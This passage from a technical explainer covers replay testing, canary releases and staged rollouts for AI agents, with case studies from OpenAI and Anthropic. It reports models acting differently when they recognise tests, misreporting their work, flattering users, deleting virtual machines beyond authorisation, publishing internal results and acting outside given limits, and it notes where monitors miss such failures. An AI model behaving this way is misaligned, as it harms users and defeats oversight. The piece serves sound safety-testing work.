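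The left side is the full forecast error. In the first ratio on the right, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulation. In the second, the model and the simulation are the same, and only the source of the conversations differs. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is accurate.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies through different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Engineers can repair a fault like that more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But all these releases were versions of one chat product within eight months, and a larger product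 change could change the traffic much more.

Traffic also shifted within a single release. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the model's standing instructions, which OpenAI also updates between releases. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of request, and they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

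A team can measure the simulation error before release by replaying the current version on its own traffic. If the simulation distorts both versions equally, the team can also correct for it:

$$\hat r(X) = r(Y)\times\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(Y\to Y)}$$

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast was. Across the nine content categories with published figures, this correction would have reduced the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold, and it would have made the forecasts for some categories worse.

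OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies on comparisons between two simulations for this reason. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol forecast that unacceptable sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, which OpenAI judged small enough to release the model. It also forecast about 40% fewer unacceptable replies on mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so either difference could be due to chance. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median simulation error was 1.2-fold for unacceptable content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

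According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A team can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the simulation and graders that produced each forecast until it has compared that forecast with real use.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI's researchers write that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. It can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one run in which the share of test answers showing awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run.

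Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming.

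| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The tests ranged from mathematics questions to long coding tasks, and some were private, so the model can't simply have remembered them. Its reasoning cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

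Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real ones. The separate copy labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and the rates on the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But this was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A candidate model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style.

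Later results with coding agents were less reassuring. According to OpenAI, models showed awareness of being tested only 0.76% of the time in the original runs behind the GPT-6 Astra comparison, against 9.6% in Astra's replays. Several models produced the original runs, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. Astra's true rate may also be higher, since it puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out. Rates of reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader measure, were almost identical in simulated and real traffic. Models still seem to suspect a test much less often in replays than in tests written for the purpose. In six alignment tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, Astra showed awareness in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour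 in these tests were not substantial evidence either way.

How much this distorts the measured failure rate depends on which requests make the agent suspect a test. Suppose the support agent never wrongly deletes a record when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a random 10% of replays, the measured rate will be about 10% below the true rate, which is a small error. If those 10% include most of the requests likely to lead to a wrong deletion, the test could miss nearly all of the deletions. The team should therefore check how often the agent suspects a test in the riskiest tasks as well as overall.

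### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying a chat reply takes little more than the conversation so far, but an agent's next step may depend on files, databases and network services that have changed since the original run. Connecting an untested candidate to the live versions would also risk the harms that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results in coding runs that may include hundreds of tool calls.

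They tested this on about 120,000 internal runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They chose the runs at random from those for which they could recover the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the final part of each run, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for an identical tool call and reproduce faults such as a lost connection
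- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated continuations of each run, shown in random order, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

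This shows that the simulated runs looked realistic to that judge, but not that they contained the right number of failures. A judge scores 50% when the two runs are alike, but also when it can't spot the differences that matter. GPT-5.4 easily detected the crude simulations, so it wasn't always guessing, but it could have missed subtler errors. In later tests, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it chose the simulated run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The newer judge may be better at the task, or the newer runs may be harder to simulate.

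A simulator that is realistic on average can also be wrong in rare conditions. Suppose half of the support agent's wrongful deletions happen after a database look-up times out, and time-outs occur in 1 of every 1,000 runs. A simulator that never produces a time-out would fool a judge in nearly every comparison, yet the forecast would miss half of the deletions. The simulator can use the original run to reproduce such faults, but only while the candidate makes similar calls. When the candidate makes different calls, the simulator has less to copy, and an update is most likely to cause new harm in those runs.

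Comparing failure rates is a better check on the simulator than comparing how the runs look. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real runs, and "just about" within the error bars according to OpenAI's summary. This is the easiest case for the simulator, because the model is likely to make the same tool calls in the replay as in the original run.

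One result from a later release is also encouraging. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's replay suggested that it would take severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside the company found increases of similar magnitude. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, and when it could not find them, it deleted work on three others. Part of the replay started from runs by a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the previous model's traffic. The card does not give the numbers behind the comparison either.

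If replay and later monitoring use the same grader, they can agree and both be wrong because the grader misses the same failures each time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes how OpenAI tested its monitor on real internal runs that people had labelled. The monitor correctly rated 97.6% of clearly severe cases and 69% of borderline ones as severe. When the researchers removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it still flagged 95% of severe cases as at least moderate but rated fewer than half as severe. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated severe, so they might have missed new kinds of failure.

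The support team can avoid many invented tool results by restoring a copy of the customer database to its state at the time of each conversation and letting the candidate read, change and delete records in the copy. A language model would then need to simulate only services outside the company's control and, if the team wants longer runs, the customer's replies.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead tests replay with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting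 failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

About 95% of the estimates from the old chats fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for a release decision.

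Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where a grader needs to know what the model believed. Predictions from WildChat were worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, where errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task with tools.

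Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour when more is at stake, or that common faults, such as giving in too easily to users, largely determine both scores. The researchers don't know which is right. They also warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models.

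All these comparisons of forecasts with real use come from OpenAI, which chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions and holds the traffic. Outsiders can't repeat the main study without similar data. Ivanov, an independent researcher, has built alignment tests that models could not distinguish from real use. That work supports the view that realistic material reduces evaluation awareness, but it doesn't test whether replay predicts failure rates. Other developers could test this with their own traffic, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to check how well public data predict their models' behaviour.

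### Rare failures and new abilities

With samples of this size, OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Replay counts replies, not runs. If a run contains four replies on average, the support agent's limit of one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 runs is one in 400,000 replies. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 replies would contain half a deletion on average. To show that the candidate meets the limit, the team would need about 1.2 million replies without a deletion, and a simulation accurate enough to make that count meaningful.

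Replay is better suited to counting blocked deletion attempts. If these occur once in every 1,000 runs, 200,000 replayed replies would contain about 50, enough to notice if the candidate made such attempts three times as often. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with importance sampling.

More replays don't help when the risky requests are missing from past traffic. Suppose the candidate can merge two customer accounts and the current version can't. Customers have had little reason to ask for merges, and the few who did were refused and probably gave up. The team could replay a million old conversations and still learn little about how often the new tool will delete the wrong record. It can write merge requests and test the candidate on them, but it won't know how often customers ask for merges, or how they phrase the requests, until some customers have the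 new version.

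## Canary releases and staged rollouts

A staged rollout lets the team learn from real use without exposing every customer at once. The team gives the candidate more users and more powers in steps, checking the results before each one. One of these steps is the canary release, in which a small random share of real traffic goes to the candidate while the rest stays on the current version. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That estimate is for conventional software, and some parts of the method are harder to apply to agents.

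### Running without the power to act

The candidate can first run beside the current version on a copy of live requests. The current version still serves the customers, and the team only records the candidate's output. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers, calls this traffic teeing. Unlike a replay of old conversations, it gives the candidate today's requests and read-only access to the current customer database. If the team copies all 200,000 daily runs and the candidate proposes a wrongful deletion once in 10,000 runs, the team has a 95% chance of seeing one within four hours, without losing any records.

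Copied traffic is realistic only until the two versions behave differently. If the current version asks the customer for an order number and the candidate would have asked for an email address, the customer's answer fits only the first question. Google also warns that copied traffic does not adequately reveal risks in systems that store data. The candidate might look up an account that the current version closed a second earlier, and then act differently than it would have if it had run alone.

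GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated agent workflows, recommends two kinds of trial before an agent may change live data. In "staged" mode, the agent lists the changes it would make, and people judge whether they are sensible. In shadow evaluation, the agent makes the changes to a disposable copy of the data. This can expose faults that a list of proposals would not. For example, two simultaneous runs might each delete a different one of two duplicate records, leaving the customer with none. GitHub also advises saving each proposal when the agent makes it, rather than reconstructing it later from logs.

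Running this stage for a week covers both weekday and weekend traffic. The team should stop if reviewers find that the agent has proposed more unauthorised deletions than the gate allows, or if blocked attempts rise by more than the agreed margin.

### Staff and volunteers

Staff usually get the candidate before customers do. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases software to a series of groups and runs a randomised comparison in each.

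| Group | Users | Usual length | Main condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no crash rate or similar measure worsens by more than about 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | As above, and staff use the product no less |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended effect, and no important measure worsens |
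| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The benefits outweigh any losses |

The researchers examined hundreds of these releases for Microsoft Office in 2018. In the two staff groups, 35% of releases significantly changed a measure that the company wanted to protect. Of these changes, 79% showed up within three days and the rest by the seventh. Because Microsoft tested each release on several measures, some of the 35% may be false alarms. In the later groups, about 30% of releases still showed significant changes, mostly too small to detect in the staff groups.

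Having staff use an agent can be valuable because they notice strange behaviour that no metric covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

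But staff don't represent customers well, because they know the product and tend to do similar work to one another. Even if their requests resembled those of customers, 500 of the support company's employees each trying the candidate twice a day for a week would produce 7,000 runs, too few to rule out a deletion rate of 1 in 3,000.

Volunteers can mislead a team too. When Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android, most volunteers who commented said they liked it. But engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of the group, and fell among those who only read them, so the team redesigned the feature. Similarly, a support company that invites its keenest customers to try the candidate might see few of the confused or angry requests that lead to wrongful deletions.

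### What a small canary can and cannot save

A random 1% of customers is a much better sample and gives the candidate version of the support agent about 2,000 runs a day. If the candidate wrongly deletes a record in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the team can expect one wrongful deletion every five days and must wait about 15 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After a full release, the same version would wrongly delete about 20 records a day.

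Reaching that 95% chance takes 30,000 runs at any share of traffic, and those runs contain three wrongful deletions on average. The canary does not reduce the number of harms needed to reveal the fault. It reduces the number that follow while people notice the fault, confirm it and roll back, meaning return users to an earlier version. Suppose the team raises the alarm at the $k$th deletion and needs another $L$ days to stop the candidate. With a share $s$ of traffic, $N$ runs a day in total and a failure rate $r$, the expected number of deletions is

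$$H = k + sNrL$$

The table uses a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a delay of two days.

| Share of traffic | Wait for a 95% chance of a deletion | Further deletions before rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 days | 0.4 |
| 5% | 3 days | 2 |
| 10% | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 50% | 7 hours | 20 |
| 100% | 3.6 hours | 40 |

If the first deletion triggers the alarm, the 1% canary costs 1.4 records on average and the full release costs 41.

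Google's guidance uses a simpler model, in which a fault that makes 20% of requests fail affects only 1% of all requests if the canary receives 5% of traffic. The model assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. That assumption is reasonable for a fault this common, since even a 1% canary of the support agent would produce 400 failures a day. It doesn't hold for rare deletions, because a 1% canary takes 100 times as long as a full release to produce the same number of deletions.

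Canary durations that suit conventional software can therefore be far too short for agents. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests running the canary for a few hours to a day, which is enough to spot a fivefold rise in crashes. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's automatic checking service can return a result with as little as five minutes of data. In five minutes, a 1% canary of the support agent would complete about seven runs.

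A small canary makes close supervision practical. If 2% of runs involve deleting a record, the agent will propose about 40 deletions a day during the canary, few enough for a person to review each one, compared with 4,000 at full release. The team can count the wrongful deletions that the reviewer refuses, and customers lose records only if the reviewer approves one by mistake. Removing the approval step later would let the agent delete records on its own, so that change should also begin with a small share of traffic.

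The team must decide in advance what will stop the canary. At this stage, one confirmed unauthorised deletion is a sensible trigger. Over a week of 14,000 runs without an approval step, this trigger would have about a 75% chance of stopping a version that makes such a deletion in 1 in 10,000 runs, but only a 1.4% chance of stopping one that does so in 1 in a million.

### Comparing the canary with the current version

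The old and new versions should run at the same time, on customers chosen at random. Xia and colleagues report that comparing the weeks before and after a release reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more, because usage varies with the day of the week, holidays and other releases. A simultaneous comparison with enough users can often detect changes below 1%.

The Netflix canary method of Lindon and colleagues works this way, using a sequential test. It compares whole distributions because an average can hide serious harm. Two versions of the Netflix app might have the same average delay before a film starts, yet one of them might keep a few viewers waiting far longer. Let $F_A(x)$ be the share of delays under the current version that are no longer than $x$, and $F_B(x)$ the same share for the candidate. The test assumes that the candidate is no slower,

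$$F_B(x) \ge F_A(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

and looks for evidence against this. If the condition holds, the candidate is at least as good on average under any measure of harm that increases with delay. Developers don't have to agree on how much worse a ten-second wait is than a five-second one.

The test puts a confidence sequence around each of the two curves, giving bands that stay valid however often anyone checks the results. It rejects the candidate as soon as the candidate's band lies wholly below the current version's at any one delay. It accepts the candidate once the bands show that $F_B$ is nowhere more than a chosen tolerance below $F_A$.

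In one real canary at Netflix, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, with a 99% interval of 11 to 255 milliseconds for the rise in the median delay. In another, a bug prevented some devices from playing films, and the test detected the fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both examples are selected successes, so they show how fast the method can be but not how often it misses a fault. Netflix also has much heavier traffic than the support agent, whose 1% canary would complete one or two runs in 65 seconds.

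The support team could use the same test on the size of refunds. A candidate might pay the same average refund as the current version by refusing many small claims and overpaying a few large ones. Under the paper's formula, a tolerance of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence requires at most about 58,000 runs of each version. That would take 29 days if the candidate handled 1% of traffic and three days if it handled 10%.

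Comparing distributions is the wrong tool for wrongful deletions, which are too rare to shift the curve noticeably. The team has to count them. Lindon and colleagues compare the waiting times between errors, but they note that this assumes a steady pattern, which is doubtful when events are rare and the test lasts for days. They suggest comparing counts instead, as Lindon and Malek do. If the canary has a share $s$ of traffic and makes $a$ attempts at an unauthorised deletion while the current version makes $b$, their measure of evidence becomes

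$$O = \frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!\;s^a(1-s)^b}$$

The test again reports a difference when $O$ reaches 20. With a 1% canary, $O$ is already 50 if the candidate makes the first attempt of the whole test, because an equally safe candidate would do so only one time in a hundred.

Suppose the current version makes a blocked deletion attempt in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The test will typically detect a difference after about five hours if the candidate makes such attempts ten times as often, and after about ten days if it makes them twice as often.

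Missing data can spoil any of these comparisons. Xia and colleagues first check whether each version has received its expected share of users. If the canary should have 2,000 runs a day but the log contains only 1,850, the gap is probably not due to chance. The candidate may be crashing before it records its worst runs.

The team also needs absolute limits, because the two versions share databases and other services. A candidate that overloads the database may slow both versions equally, and the comparison will show no difference. Automatic checks that learn from past releases can also come to treat dangerous behaviour as normal. Davidovič and Beyer warn that this will eventually happen with Google's service if engineers keep retrying a release after a real fault.

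### Larger shares and soak periods

After a clean canary, the team raises the share in steps. If $n$ runs have produced no unauthorised deletion, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at $3/n$. At the next share $s$, the candidate could therefore be deleting as many as

$$\frac{3sN}{n}$$

records a day. After 14,000 clean runs, this is about 4 a day at a 10% share and 43 at full release, which is a good reason not to jump from 1% to everyone. The table gives one possible schedule.

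| Share | Days | Total runs so far | Upper bound if there are no deletions | Possible deletions a day at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7 | 154,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 354,000 | 1 in 118,000 | 1.7 |

The candidate would meet the owner's limit of 1 in 100,000 after 16 days, compared with 150 days if the share stayed at 1%. These figures assume that runs are independent and that deletions are reliably detected. A rule that allows no deletions will sometimes stop a good version, as it would in a test before release. The team might therefore plan for more runs and allow one deletion at the larger shares.

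Each step needs a soak period, a fixed minimum time at one share of traffic. Microsoft calls these "bake times" and requires them for Azure, its cloud service. Business customers may log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a fault can stay hidden until the users it affects arrive. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promises soak periods and gradual rollouts after faults that included a bug in sessions resumed after an hour idle.

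Waiting longer does not always add much. For one crash measure in Microsoft's first staff group, extending the test from 7 days to 14 added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change from 10% to 8%. The soak period should therefore have both a minimum length and a minimum number of runs, because a week with few runs might otherwise satisfy the rule with little evidence.

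When an update fixes a harmful fault, a slow rollout prolongs the harm. If the current version wrongly deletes 20 records a day and the candidate deletes none, keeping the candidate at 1% for 15 days would let the current version delete almost 300 more. Microsoft allows faster releases in rare emergencies, such as a critical security flaw. For the support agent, switching off the deletion tool in the current version would stop the damage without rushing the candidate.

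Full release can reveal actions too rare to appear at the earlier steps, so the same alarms should stay on. The team can also keep a few per cent of customers on the previous version for several more weeks. If failures rise later, the team can then compare the two versions over the same period, rather than only comparing results before and after the release.

### Assigning customers and handling long runs

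If the software chooses a version separately for each run, a customer may switch back and forth between the current version and the canary. Google points out that a canary's response can change the same user's next request, which the current version may then receive. The team should therefore keep each customer on one version throughout the canary release.

When people share data, the team should assign the whole organisation. Otherwise, the candidate might delete a record for one employee and cause a run by the current version to fail when a colleague asks for it. But this choice reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 30,000 canary runs come from 100 organisations, with 300 runs each, and the correlation within organisations is only 0.02. The design effect is

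$$D = 1 + 299 \times 0.02 = 6.98$$

so the runs provide as much information as about 4,300 independent ones. If there are no deletions, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete unit of work takes. If customers take two days to confirm an account merge, a one-day canary will contain no completed merges. Its results will come only from shorter tasks, which may be safer. The team should attribute each failure to the version that started the run and keep unfinished runs in the record.

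A run should normally finish on the version that started it. If the software changes versions halfway through an account merge, the new version may misread a plan the old one wrote. When the team stops a dangerous candidate, however, letting its open runs finish would allow further harm, and ending them abruptly could leave accounts half merged. It is probably safest to revoke the deletion and refund tools first, then pass the open cases to people.

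A fault in the candidate can persist in memory after the canary ends. For example, the candidate might wrongly note that a customer has agreed to the deletion of old records, and after a rollback the current version might read that note and delete them. The team can label every stored note with the version that wrote it, and remove or review the candidate's notes before the current version uses them. Memory can also make the candidate look better than it is early in the canary, because it is still relying on notes written by the current version.

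### What rollback cannot restore

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends releasing an agent update to 5–10% of traffic first and being able to roll it back within five minutes. It also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter and returning to a version the team has explicitly marked as good, because the previous version may have been in use for only an hour. The rollback has to restore the agent's instructions, tool permissions and decision limits as well as the model.

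Five minutes is a good target for rollback, but for rare harms the delay before anyone notices matters much more. A version that wrongly deletes 20 records a day at full release deletes 0.07 on average during a five-minute rollback, but 200 if nobody notices for ten days.

Late reports can also make a faulty canary look safe. Suppose the time before a customer notices a wrongly deleted record follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days. By the end of a seven-day stage, customers will have noticed only 28% of the wrongful deletions made during it. The team should therefore check deletions in the database log every day rather than wait for complaints, and extend the soak period for harms that only customers can recognise.

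Rolling back the software does not undo what the agent has already done. Customers may have spent refunds issued by mistake, and other people may have read personal data the agent disclosed. In one case OpenAI describes, a model published results that it had been instructed to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

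Making deletion reversible before the canary begins is a better safeguard than database backups, because restoring yesterday's whole database would erase today's legitimate changes. When the agent deletes a record, the database can hide it for 30 days before destroying it, and the agent should not be able to shorten that period. Under the same assumption about customers' delays, customers would notice about 95% of wrongful deletions in time for the company to restore the records. This delay may be unacceptable where a customer has a right to immediate deletion, so those requests should go to a person until the candidate has a longer track record.

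## Updates that passed their checks and failed in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several releases that passed their checks and then went wrong in use. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are described in enough detail to examine what the companies tested, what they missed, and whether more testing of the same kind would have helped.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. GPT-4o was a chat model rather than an agent, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's release gate in unusual detail.

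Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in a live comparison with the old one. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use.

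OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. No release test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update despite the testers' concerns, and it did so because of the positive test results and user feedback.

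By Sunday, April 27, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days.

The trial was misleading partly because of how OpenAI had trained the update. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. In the trial, OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people was likely to do well. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely without revealing the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI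 promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The support agent could fail in the same way. If customers give high ratings when they receive refunds, a version that grants refunds too easily will do well in a canary release judged on ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good.

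### Faults in Anthropic's serving system

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that three separate faults in the system that ran the models caused the problem. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The second was a server setting that corrupted some output from three models. The third, a compiler fault in the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

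According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Sonnet 4 had problems from August 5 to September 4, and these became more common from August 29. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes of all the reported problems.

Anthropic requires its models to perform equally well on the three kinds of hardware it uses, but its internal checks did not promptly catch faults that lowered Claude's quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company found them only after numerous complaints. Each fault had different symptoms and affected a different share of requests, so the complaints showed no single cause and at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous monitoring and better debugging tools.

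Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that these remedies relied on more evaluation of the models' answers, when the company seemed to lack ordinary tests of individual software components. His objection is fair for the compiler fault, because a program can compare the shortlist of tokens with an exact calculation. A mismatch would be evidence of a fault, without anyone judging thousands of answers.

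When a company rents its model, such a fault may never reach the release gate, because the gate runs only when there is a candidate to test. The fault can also affect the candidate and the current version equally, so that comparing them doesn't reveal it. The support team therefore needs to run a fixed set of tasks on the live service at regular intervals, even when it has no update planned.

A team can use a cheaper check to decide when to run the full set. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a hosted model and looks for changes in the returned probabilities. It estimates the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Two suppliers told the researchers they could not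 share details of suspected changes. The method works only if the supplier reveals token probabilities, and it can't show whether a change made the model worse.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, three changes to the software and instructions around the model made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worse for many users. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's own account.

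| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | No fault found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| New instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | No regression in several weeks of internal testing |

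Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because, at high effort, the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most stayed on the new default. The company restored the old default after customers said they would rather have better answers and choose less effort for simple tasks.

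The second change was meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. An agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. As the agent lost more of this record, users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

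The third change told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect, using a wider range of tests than it had run before the release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of tests or the result's uncertainty. A single bad score among many tests can be due to chance, but a drop of the same size in two models makes that less likely.

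Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the faults or distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied nothing was wrong, which left some users feeling that it had dismissed their evidence.

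InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had begun editing code sooner, with less research beforehand, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found. The audit illustrates what tests on patterns of behaviour, such as those in AgentAssay, can add when pass rates look normal.

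Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts. It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's instructions.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI caught the fourth failure during staff trials, before any customer had the model. Its long-running model had taken unwanted actions, which led OpenAI to pause it. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes outside the limits it had been given.

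OpenAI had designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time. Over a long run, a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The support agent, for instance, might have permission to mark accounts as closed and to delete the records of closed accounts. A check on each action could approve both steps, and an active customer would lose their records.

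The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

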